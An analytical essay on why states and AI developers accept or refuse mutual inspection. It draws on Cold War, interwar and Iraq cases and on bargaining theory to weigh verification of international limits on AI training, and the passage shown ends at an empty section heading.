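The CIA's 1951 paper *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* estimated what each superpower would learn from mutual inspections and included a plan for protecting the American lead. Under the scheme it assessed, both countries would declare all their forces and weapons in phases, and inspectors would check the declarations. The Soviets already knew far more about the United States than the Americans knew about them, so negotiators could probably arrange the early phases to favour the Americans. This would be harder in later phases, and the danger would grow that the Soviets would gain more.

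The CIA proposed limiting inspectors mostly to counting. They would check numbers, types and sizes as freely as possible, but would avoid technical specifications and performance data. The scheme would completely exclude sensitive research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons, because they were "the measure of US technological superiority". Both countries would take each step at the same time. The agency accepted that these limits would also reduce what the Americans learned.

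It then doubted that the limits would hold. It expected that it would be very hard to stop the Soviets from learning in an early phase what the Americans meant to reveal later or never, and saw "grave danger" that the Soviets would succeed in exploiting the system.

The estimate supports the premise that inspectors learn some of what produced a lead. It gives weaker support to the conclusion that a leader should refuse inspection, because the CIA looked for a kind that avoided the most valuable secrets. The estimate was also only a forecast, and the two governments never carried out the scheme, so nobody found out whether the limits would have worked. The CIA was already convinced that the Soviets would enter any such agreement in bad faith. A 1954 review, which Coe and Vaynman quote, contains the warning about exploitation in almost the same words, so it adds little.

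The CIA's distinction between counting things and examining how they work fits a cap on AI training much better than it fits a rule against certain kinds of research, because inspectors could check a cap partly by counting chips.

### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

In 2001 the United States refused inspections that almost every other government in the talks was ready to accept. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but contains no verification measures. Its members had been negotiating a protocol to strengthen it since 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had produced a 218-page compromise that included declarations and visits to facilities. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that by 24 July over 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had backed it as the basis for a decision. The next day the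 American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. The Acronym Institute reported that many delegates were shocked that he also rejected the whole idea of a legally binding protocol. The talks then collapsed, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

Mahley explained the decision in a speech published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), arguing mainly that the protocol wouldn't work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, possibly tens of thousands, and they kept changing. Chemical weapons were easier to check because relatively few plants make the immediate ingredients and those plants are recognisable, whereas almost any sizeable biology facility could do weapons work. Inspectors would therefore visit a random sample of an almost random sample of sites, mostly in countries unlikely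 to be cheating. Mahley said his government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible, and that even those would not have given useful, accurate or complete information.

If inspections would provide no useful assurance, as Mahley concluded, then any exposure is too much. But he did not give the analysis behind his conclusion, and other experts disagreed. James Leonard, a former American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, had told Congress that month that finishing the imperfect protocol would make the United States safer (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). Pearson, Dando and Sims called the rejection a "huge mistake" in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001).

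Daley concludes more generally from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification that instruments limit what inspectors can detect, but politicians decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from the seismologists. Opponents of a ban could also point out that a country might muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions, and opponents could choose the ones that made cheating look easiest. Mahley likewise set a very high standard when he asked for an inventory of facilities that was accurate, timely and permanently complete.

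His second concern was biodefence, the research that protects people against biological weapons. Mahley said that the United States had the most extensive programme described by any participant, so it had more at risk than anyone else. Limited declarations would let a cheat hide work in sites it didn't have to declare, while declarations broad enough to cover all biodefence would make the risk to American secrets "truly unbearable". Coe and Vaynman quote the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who believe that the United States gave up inspections "primarily to protect its own biodefense program". Coe and Vaynman apply this judgement to American opposition in 1991, but the quoted passage covers the 1990s as a whole. It therefore supports the biodefence explanation but isn't direct evidence about the decision of July 2001.

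The third concern was trade secrets. A competitor could learn about a company's market from its production capacity, and about its efficiency from the layout of its plant. The draft let companies hide such things, but Mahley thought they could never be sure what inspectors had inferred. A rival could also make a false accusation, which the company could disprove only at a cost. One delegation answered that commercial secrets were "the concern of only a few advanced countries" and wanted the references to them deleted. Mahley also reported a demand that export controls among the members end once the protocol took effect. States behind in biotechnology saw the protocol partly as a way to get access to the technology, which the leader was unwilling to give.

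Trade secrets were probably the weakest of these reasons. The United States had already accepted the risk to companies when it supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sent inspectors to commercial plants. Mahley used his strongest language about biodefence. But exposure alone doesn't explain the refusal, because he tied the risks to the lack of any matching benefit and also doubted that the Senate would approve the text. The public record best fits the view that the government expected almost no assurance from inspection, too little to justify the exposure, above all of biodefence.

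His argument about thousands of sites applies only partly to AI. Large training runs are more like chemical plants than biology laboratories because they need special facilities. Small-scale research is closer to biology because it can happen almost anywhere. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected regulators to be able to focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies, and noted that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield's case depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing.

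Mahley's complaint about who would receive most of the visits also applies. If the United States had 16 times as much AI computing power as China and inspectors divided their visits in proportion, 16 of every 17 visits would be to American sites. Negotiators could avoid this by giving each side the same number of visits, but each visit in China would then cover a much larger share of the country's computing than each visit in the United States.

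### Secrets that leak anyway

Inspection weakens a leader's advantage only if a rival learns more from it than it would have learned anyway, and the difference may be small. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks the security of AI developers on a scale from one to five. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached level three, so none could be relied on to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a state's intelligence service. Companies may have improved since, but if that is still true, an inspector would often see things a determined rival could steal.

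Knowledge also spreads through people. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Microsoft founded its Asian research laboratory in 1998, and the laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the same laboratory introduced residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research, so knowledge moved in both directions. But the team published its design, and most of the knowledge a leader now fears losing is unpublished.

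A leader can respond in two ways to the argument that its poor security already lets its secrets out. First, theft is uncertain, and a stolen document may be out of date or wrong, while inspectors would come regularly and see records that the leader itself had certified. Second, the leader may be planning to stop the leaks. If ChinaTalk's estimate is roughly right, better security could add months to the American lead, and the leader would lose some of those months if an inspection reopened the same channels. The argument is therefore good when the leader has no plans to improve its security, but weak when it is about to do so.

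### What a leader gives up by refusing

Inspection agreements between rivals normally go both ways, so a leader that refuses inspection also loses the chance to inspect the laggard. In the 1990s, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, the United States gave up the chance to routinely inspect Russian biodefence sites, even though the Soviet Union had run an enormous biological weapons programme and doubts remained about whether it had ended.

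A leader can be badly wrong in its confidence that it would notice a rival catching up. In December 1947, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, American intelligence analysts thought it almost certain that the Soviets could not produce one before 1951. By July 1948 they had moved the earliest possible date to mid-1950 and named mid-1953 as the most probable. A history published by the CIA describes them as "both more confident—and more wrong-headed" by then. They repeated the projection on 24 August 1949. Five days later the Soviets exploded their first bomb, almost four years before the date the analysts thought most likely and several months before the earliest they thought possible.

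Inspectors might not have prevented the mistake, because the Soviets would have had to let them in and show them the right places, and the inspections would have had to happen in time. Daley makes the same point about timing in AI. If the other side discovers a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, it learns what happened but gets no warning.

The leader's choice depends heavily on its beliefs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100 to the leader. It thinks it has a 30 percent chance of getting one in secret and a 20 percent chance if it admits the laggard's inspectors, so admitting them lowers its expected gain by 10. In return, its own inspectors might find that the laggard is about to overtake it. The leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance of that, and that an early warning would prevent a loss of 40.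 The warning is therefore worth 4 to the leader, which is less than 10, so it refuses.

A leader that expected its advantage to fade might think inspection would cut its chance of a monopoly from 3 percent to 2 percent. It would then lose only 1 from inspection, and it would accept. But the first leader may have misjudged its rival. If the true chance that the laggard is about to overtake it is 30 percent, the warning is worth 12 and refusing was a mistake. The leader is also less likely to discover the mistake in time, because it turned down the inspections that might have revealed it.

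## The bluff value of uncertainty, and which side holds it

A rival can learn from an inspection even if it finds nothing it can copy, because the inspection may correct its view of how strong the other side is. If the rival had overestimated a party, it had probably been offering that party better terms, or avoiding a fight with it, because of that mistake. What the party gains from the mistake is its bluff value, and an accurate inspection destroys it. Bluff value belongs to whichever side its rival overestimates, which need not be the side with the more impressive secrets. A laggard can have a lot of it if it looks close behind, and a leader has none if its rivals don't realise how far ahead it is.

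### Why rivals don't just tell each other the truth

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) tries to explain why states fight when war is costly to both. Both sides would have done better to agree on the war's result beforehand and save the cost. Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. In general, if state A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides fractions cA and cB of the prize, the range for A's share runs from p − cA to p + cB.

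The range can disappear when the two sides disagree about their strength. If each state is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Fearon thinks this disagreement needs explaining. Two rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could both avoid the cost of a war by sharing what they know.

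States A and B don't honestly tell each other how willing they are to fight, because each wants as much as it can get of the $100 they are dividing. Suppose B can announce how willing it is to fight before A decides how much to take. If some announcement led A to take less, every B would make it, whether it was willing to fight or not. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and ignores it. To convince A, B has to do something that a weaker state would find too costly or dangerous, such as mobilising its army, and this can itself lead to war.

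In 1904, before their war with Japan, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at even. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how far its own army had improved. It couldn't just announce this, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

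Private information makes such failures possible but not inevitable. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is a bit like explaining why a coin landed on heads.

An inspector could give rivals a report on each other's strength that they have some reason to believe, which the states in Fearon's account lack. The report would still be incomplete. Coe and Vaynman point out that the balance of power and a state's resolve are harder to observe than whether the state is arming. Likewise, an inspector who tests an AI model measures only one part of its owner's strength.

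### What a bluff is worth

Suppose two sides are dividing 100, and a conflict, such as an unrestrained AI race, would reduce each side's payoff by 10. Each side can insist on the amount it expects from conflict, and its rival offers exactly its own estimate of that amount. The numbers are invented, and the two rows describe separate cases.

| Side | Chance of winning, as its rival sees it | True chance | What it gets uninspected | What it gets once inspectors report | Bluff value |
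|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard | 50% | 30% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Leader | 80% | 65% | 70 | 55 | 15 |

The cost of conflict appears in both amounts and cancels out, so bluff value is 100 times the difference between the believed chance and the true one, regardless of which side is ahead. The laggard has more to lose here only because its rival's mistake is bigger.

Real rivals are usually unsure, which makes the bluff less reliable. Suppose the leader doesn't know whether the laggard is weak, with a 30 percent chance of winning, or strong, with a 50 percent chance. If the leader offers 40, either would accept, and the leader keeps 60. If it offers 20, a weak laggard accepts and the leader keeps 80, but a strong one refuses and the leader gets only 40 from the conflict that follows. Offering 40 is better only if the leader thinks the laggard is more likely than not to be strong. Otherwise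 it offers 20, and a weak laggard gains nothing by bluffing.

So uncertainty helps a weak side only if its rival leans towards thinking it is strong or is very afraid of conflict. If the damage to each side from conflict were 20 instead of 10, the rival would make the safe offer if it saw a one-in-three chance that the other side was strong. This helps to explain why some weak states are deliberately ambiguous about their weapons.

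### The four cases

A party can be ahead or behind, and its rival can overestimate or underestimate it.

| | Its rival overestimates it | Its rival underestimates it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ahead** | Wants to keep the rival from measuring the lead, and so resists tests of its best models | Wants to show its strength and get better terms, unless the rival would respond by speeding up |
| **Behind** | Wants to hide how far behind it is, and may avoid any inspection that measures capability | Wants to show how close it is, unless the leader would respond by holding it back |

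An underestimated party has less to gain from inspection than one might expect. Suppose two sides are dividing a stake worth 100, and conflict would reduce each side's payoff by 10. The leader would win 80 percent of the time, but its rival thinks the figure is 65 percent and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of 55. The leader can expect 70 from conflict, so it refuses, and the two sides lose 20 between them. If inspectors corrected the rival's mistake, the rival would offer 70 and there would be no conflict. The leader gets 70 either way, while the rival gets 30 instead of 10, so the whole benefit of inspecting the leader goes to its rival. The leader has a reason to allow inspection only if it gets a share of the 20 saved, as it probably would in a real negotiation.

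The stronger side may also have a reason to hide its strength. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) models a state that knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a demand of an opponent that doesn't know. If the opponent rejects the demand, it can mobilise extra forces before the two fight, but this is worth the cost only against a strong state. A strong state therefore wants the opponent to think it is strong during bargaining but weak if bargaining fails.

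Slantchev finds that under some conditions a strong state will sometimes make the modest demand that a weak one would make. It could have won better terms by revealing its strength, but the opponent is more likely to accept the modest demand, and will be unprepared if it fights instead.

In the example above, suppose the laggard would win half the time against an unprepared leader but only 35 percent of the time against a prepared one. The leader thinks the laggard would win 30 percent of the time, so it offers 20. If inspectors revealed the laggard's true strength, the leader could prepare and would need to offer only 25. If the laggard keeps its strength hidden and refuses the 20, it can expect 40 from conflict. So the laggard does better by keeping inspectors out, even though it is stronger than the leader thinks.

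Slantchev finds that strong states feign weakness more often when preparing is expensive for the opponent, because the opponent then needs more convincing before it prepares. They do it less often when the opponent has more to gain from preparing, because although surprise would then be more valuable, the opponent would also be more likely to prepare as a precaution.

Slantchev's main historical case is China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 American officials decided to continue into North Korea, partly because they saw few of the preparations they expected if China meant to fight. China was secretly moving more than 300,000 soldiers across the border and hiding them under camouflage by day. In late November the American command estimated that it faced at most about 70,000. The Chinese army then defeated its offensive. China could have shown its forces earlier and perhaps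 deterred the advance, but American aircraft might have destroyed them before they reached the fighting. Slantchev assumes that China would have preferred deterrence to war. Some historians disagree, and if China wanted to fight, its secrecy needs no special explanation.

A side that refuses inspection is therefore not necessarily weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, show that the transparency–security trade-off can also lead a strong country to refuse inspection and end up at war, because inspectors who confirmed its strength would find its weak point too.

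In AI, an underestimated laggard might fear that revealing its strength would bring tighter export controls on chips. A Chinese developer with an unreleased model close to the American frontier could impress customers by showing it, but might also lose access to the hardware it needs for the next one. An underestimated leader might instead fear an attack. Fearon's second explanation of war, the commitment problem, can lead to war even when neither side has secrets. If a state expects its rival to become much stronger, it may attack now, because the rival can't bind itself not to use its strength later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, considers this a bigger danger than private information in a race for superintelligent AI. If that is right, a leader about to pull far ahead may prefer that nobody knows.

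### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in intercontinental missiles, or soon would be, but it was actually behind. The Soviet Union had already made a missile threat it could not carry out. During the Suez crisis of 1956 it threatened Britain with rockets, although the missile it had could not reach England and the one that could had not yet flown. A former American codebreaker, whose memoir the Defense Department has released, heard years later from a British officer that the threat led Britain to recall two of four bomber squadrons. The account is second-hand, but if true, it is an unusually clear example of a bluff that worked.

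In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the country had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, traces American fears of falling behind to that year. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, warned of a gap that would probably be most critical from 1960 to 1964. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about how fast his factories were making missiles. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agency had forecast in 1960 that the Soviets would have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected 200 and the Army and Navy expected 50.

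The Soviet Union had turned down mutual aerial photography in 1955, but the Americans took pictures anyway. Their U-2 spy planes found no large missile force, though they photographed only parts of the country before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. The Corona satellites, which returned their first pictures that August, covered far more ground. In January 1961 the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined the photographs themselves. The Soviet launchers were big enough to spot easily, and none appeared, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. Gilpatric told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March they had concluded that the idea of a missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off".

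The official estimates took longer to change. A memorandum of 6 September, published by the State Department, gives a range from "a few" launchers to 125 and calls the standing estimate of 50 to 100 "probably too high". The intelligence estimate issued two weeks later, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), contains a "sharp downward revision". The encyclopedia article puts the new figure at no more than 25.

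On 21 October Gilpatric made the American view public in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts. Gilpatric claimed that after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could still hit back with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. Fearon's theory suggests that rivals should ignore boasts, but this one was unusual because Soviet leaders already knew how few missiles they had. Gilpatric only had to show that the Americans knew it too, and making the claim without a good count of Soviet missiles would have been reckless.

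The United States had been ahead but underestimated, and it behaved as the table predicts. The State Department memorandum *U.S. Public Position on our Defense Capability* expressed concern that many opinion leaders abroad believed America was behind, and urged building "an image of superior and growing strength". Washington also had little reason to feign weakness, because it wanted to deter an attack. Gilpatric stressed that its forces could survive one, so revealing their size did it little harm.

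The Soviet Union's losses are harder to measure. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Gilpatric said that one purpose of the speech was to influence Moscow in the dispute over access to Berlin. But Khrushchev had withdrawn his year-end deadline for a German peace treaty on 17 October, four days before the speech, so the speech can't have caused that retreat. Most clearly, the Soviets could no longer rely on Americans to overrate them. Many historians think Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

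Soviet boasting caused only part of the mistake. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the American forecasts as "reasonable, although erroneous". They concerned missiles the Soviets might build later, which no photograph could show. The gap was also useful in American politics, and Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported that Republicans later called it the "grand deception" of the 1960 election campaign. A side can therefore gain bluff value without lying if its rival has its own reasons to fear the worst.

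### When a bluff backfires

A convincing bluff can backfire by frightening the rival into getting stronger. Gilpatric's speech listed several measures to strengthen American forces, including faster delivery of Polaris missile submarines and more production capacity for the Minuteman missile. By the Cuban crisis of October 1962 the United States had about 170 ICBMs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence*. After a few years of exaggerated respect, the Soviets faced a much stronger opponent.

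The bluff was probably only partly to blame for this. The Americans had begun their missile programmes before Kennedy took office, and his administration sped them up after its senior officials had decided that the missile gap was imaginary. Gilpatric justified the build-up by pointing to improvements the Soviets would probably make. Still, fear of the gap had helped create the political demand for more missiles, and the programmes continued after the fear had gone.

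In the bargaining example, the laggard that looks stronger than it is gains an extra 20 a year. Suppose the bluff lasts four years, but the leader responds by strengthening itself, so that the laggard's true chance of winning falls from 30 to 20 percent. Once the truth is out, the laggard gets 10 a year instead of the 20 it would have had if it had never bluffed. After eight years of losing 10 a year, it has lost the 80 it gained from the bluff.

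Whether a laggard gains from bluffing therefore depends on how long the bluff lasts and how strongly the rival reacts. The laggard loses little if its rival would race ahead regardless, but may lose a lot if looking harmless would have kept the rival calm. Better satellites or more leaks from companies shorten the time a bluff can work, so the laggard gives up less by accepting an honest inspection.

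### An overestimated AI leader

Suppose an American developer has the best public model and hints that it is privately running a much stronger one, when the private model is only slightly better. The hints help the developer attract investors and staff, and may persuade rivals to accept worse terms in an agreement to slow down. The developer would lose these advantages if a rival's inspector tested the private model.

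A country can also have bluff value without anyone hinting at a hidden lead. The United States has far more AI chips than China, so officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect that American labs are hiding a bigger lead than their released models show. If they are wrong, the United States has bluff value. It could let inspectors count its chips, which would only make it look stronger, while refusing tests of unreleased models. It might also publish results on benchmarks it chooses and object when outsiders want to choose them.

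Refusing tests is weak evidence that a leader is overestimated, because a leader whose private models really are far ahead could refuse the same tests to protect its methods. One way to tell them apart would be to offer a test that reveals only a score. A leader worried only about its methods should accept, while an overestimated leader would still refuse, to hide its score. But a leader about to pull far ahead might refuse too, to avoid alarming its rivals.

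The bluff could also backfire on an AI leader. A laggard that believes it is about to lose for good may steal more, spend more or break an agreement sooner than one that thinks it is a few months behind. If rivals overestimate the leader's advantage, and the leader fears this reaction more than it values better terms, it would have a reason to invite inspectors in to show how small its lead is.

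## The laggard's fear of exposing weakness

A party may want to keep inspectors out even when its rival already knows roughly how strong it is overall. Inspectors could show the rival where the weak points are, show an ally that a promise of help is empty, or show opponents at home how to bring the government down. Refusing out of fear of any of these audiences makes sense only if inspectors would reveal something the audience doesn't already know, the audience would act on it, and the damage would outweigh the benefits of the agreement.

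### A rival that might strike first

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange information about their armed forces and let each other photograph military sites from the air. The proposal became known as Open Skies. In *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles (1955) reported that it had caught the British and French by surprise.

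The Soviet leaders responded at the buffet that evening. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, described Nikita Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev said the flights would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. He also objected that the plan left existing weapons alone and even allowed for more. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, that Zhukov would surely have given a great many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true in wartime.

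Both sides had a point. A photograph of an airfield with no bombers ready to fly reassures a country that fears a surprise attack, but it also shows a country planning one that the airfield is an easy target.

Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that his father refused inspection because he feared the West might be tempted to launch a nuclear strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. Western leaders assumed that the Soviets were hiding something dangerous, when they were actually hiding their weakness.

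This is a son's recollection, and his father could hardly have given Eisenhower such a reason, but it fits what Soviet officials said at the time. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, argued that aerial inspection would reveal so much that it would be "frightening rather than reassuring", according to a second Dulles telegram (1955). He added that Moscow might accept it as part of a comprehensive disarmament plan. Dulles saw this as progress, because the Soviets had never accepted it on any terms.

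Molotov's condition makes sense for a weak country, which has less to fear from exposure once its rival has fewer weapons. A 1959 Soviet proposal to the United Nations followed the same reasoning. According to Coe and Vaynman, it divided disarmament into stages and tied the amount of inspection to the amount of disarmament.

American officials came to see the refusals similarly. A top secret paper of 1963, which Coe and Vaynman quote, identified military vulnerability as the main Soviet concern, because inspectors might find new targets for an American strike on Soviet forces. The second concern was political, since Soviet leaders objected to any authority on their territory that they didn't control. But in 1959 they signed the Antarctic Treaty, which allowed on-site inspections on a continent where these could reveal little about Soviet forces.

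Refusing Open Skies didn't hide Soviet weakness for long. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and after the first flight Khrushchev felt that the Americans must be "chortling over our impotence", according to American Heritage. The United States did not attack, so he may have exaggerated the danger, though gaps in the U-2 coverage may have made the Americans more cautious.

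China still makes a version of this argument. Since its first nuclear test in 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but it has never published a full account of how many warheads it has or where it keeps them. Chinese strategists argue that a small force survives partly because an attacker can't be sure of finding all of it. Keeping the total secret also helps, because an attacker who knows it can tell when every warhead has been found. A country with thousands of warheads can be more open with less risk.

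In August 2025 China's foreign ministry said it was neither reasonable nor realistic to expect China to join nuclear disarmament talks with the United States and Russia, because China's nuclear forces were not on the same level as theirs. In a white paper on arms control that November, the government repeated that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires, but it didn't say how many weapons that was.

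The argument for secrecy weakens as the force grows. The Pentagon estimated that China had over 600 warheads in 2024, about three times its estimate for 2020. A force of that size is harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so China needs secrecy less than it did. Secrecy also makes it harder for other countries to tell a modest expansion from a race to catch up, and they may respond to the one they fear more.

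### An ally that might stop relying on the guarantee

In February 1932 governments began negotiating general disarmament at a conference in Geneva. France wanted any limits on armies and air forces to come with inspections, so that it could be sure Germany stayed weaker. France and Britain both believed inspections could work, because the Allies had supervised German disarmament quite closely after the First World War. But a general treaty would also subject Britain to inspection.

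The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how depleted some stocks of war material were. The following year the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, called the problem the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked. Coe and Vaynman quote an argument from the record of a ministerial committee of June 1933 that permanent, rigorous inspection would show France that this promise was "of no use at all".

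These papers are unusually strong evidence because ministers and officials wrote them for each other. A government that refuses inspection rarely admits in public that it has too little ammunition. The papers don't show what France would have done with the information. It might have built up its own forces, looked for other allies or taken a harder line on German rearmament, and Britain wanted none of these.

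Britain's secrecy was bad for France, which was relying on a guarantee that British ministers themselves thought might look worthless. In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, which the Locarno treaty required Germany to keep free of soldiers, and neither Britain nor France used force to stop them. Public opinion and politics mattered as well as weapons, so empty stores may not have caused the British decision, but France still had good reason to want to know how much the guarantee was worth.

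Coe and Vaynman blame British resistance to inspection for the failure of attempts at general disarmament. That claim is probably too strong for 1933, because Hitler came to power in January and Germany left the disarmament conference in October. An agreement might well have failed even if Britain had opened its stores to inspectors. The claim is more plausible for the late 1920s and 1932.

The British case also reveals a gap in Coe and Vaynman's model. In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections don't affect how either side would do in a conflict. But the model has only two players, so it leaves out the possibility that opening up to inspectors causes an ally to leave. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a deal saved 2 units of value that conflict would have destroyed. If the inspected side lost 3 units because its ally left, the other side couldn't make up the loss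 even by handing over all 2 units. The deal would fail even if the inspectors learned nothing the other side could use.

### Opponents at home

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. It kept severe economic sanctions in place and tied them to Iraq's cooperation with inspectors. Iraq secretly destroyed its stocks that summer and suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once the sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors until 1998. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

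Iraq turned inspectors away even when it had nothing left to hide. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, whose evidence Coe and Vaynman use, argues that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was covertly helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. His presidential palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to search them, but a search would also show how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office, the agency that had hidden the weapons programmes, was also in charge of his personal safety, so inspectors who questioned its staff about the weapons would also learn about his security.

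Three pieces of evidence support this explanation. In captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces, the security office or similar sites. The danger was real, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup.

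The most common alternative explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, to believe that he still had the weapons. Koblentz finds no evidence for this and plenty against it. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on the captured records, reports no new evidence for it either. According to the chapter, Iraq destroyed and hid traces of its old programmes so that the United Nations would declare it free of weapons sooner. Such a declaration would have ruined a bluff aimed at Iran.

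One piece of evidence does point towards Iran. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. But a prisoner's account of his motives is weaker evidence than recordings from the time, and this one describes a fear of exposing weak points, which differs from pretending to have weapons. Saddam could have feared both Iran and his opponents at home, but the obstructed visits centred on the sites that protected him, which suggests that his opponents at home worried him more.

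A stronger challenge to Koblentz concerns the early 1990s, when, according to the chapter, Iraqi officials mostly feared punishment. They thought every new admission would anger the United States and embarrass the countries that wanted to ease sanctions, so they admitted only what they believed inspectors already knew. The chapter gives more weight to the threat to the regime later in the decade, especially after 1998, when American law openly called for Saddam's removal. The two explanations fit together reasonably well, because inspectors began seeking access to palaces and security offices in earnest only after 1995.

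Some of the concealment also had causes inside the government. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their subordinates. Officials were afraid to disclose things even with permission, in case it angered Saddam, and they hid their failures from him as much as from the United Nations.

In the 1980s, Soviet leaders reconsidered their objections to missile inspections and concluded that the military was resisting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. They decided that inspections might embarrass the generals but would barely affect the balance of power, and they dropped their objections. A government should therefore be wary when the officials who warn against an inspection are the ones whose work the inspectors would examine.

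Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them and the war would not have happened. This seems too strong. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Even inspections that posed no danger to him would have offered him little in return, though they might have removed the main American argument for war, that Iraq was hiding weapons.

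### Weak compared with whom

Neither Britain nor Iraq fits the definition of a laggard very well. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed Britain as many battleships as the United States and more than any other country, so Britain was a joint leader at sea. It feared inspection because it had promised more than its stores could support. Iraq was far behind the United States on every military measure, but that gap was well known. Saddam's regime was much stronger than the domestic opponents he was worried about.

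Even the United States, which had the world's largest economy, had this fear between the wars. According to Coe and Vaynman, it opposed inspections partly because Japan might learn too much about American defences in the Philippines, which were weak.

Each of these governments had less than it needed, whether to honour a guarantee, hold a distant territory or survive a coup. A party can fall short in this way wherever it ranks, and moving up the ranking won't necessarily close the gap. If Britain had doubled its stocks and also guaranteed Poland, it might have feared inspectors just as much.

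The distinction affects what a negotiator should offer. If a laggard objects because an agreement would make its inferior rank permanent, the agreement could let it catch up before the limits apply. That would not help a government like Iraq's, which would need inspectors to stay away from particular places or the other side to stop trying to overthrow it. A laggard can also reduce its commitments to allies. Britain could have accepted inspectors more easily if it had first told France privately how little help to expect, although the alliance might have suffered anyway.

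A party's objections are a clue to what it fears exposing. A party worried about its rank will probably resist any measurement of the thing it lags in, while one worried about a commitment will object to particular sites and records. Iraq let inspectors into many places but blocked them from those that protected Saddam. The Admiralty was relaxed about counting warships, which it thought needed no inspectors, but alarmed about counting supplies.

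### What a laggard in AI might hide

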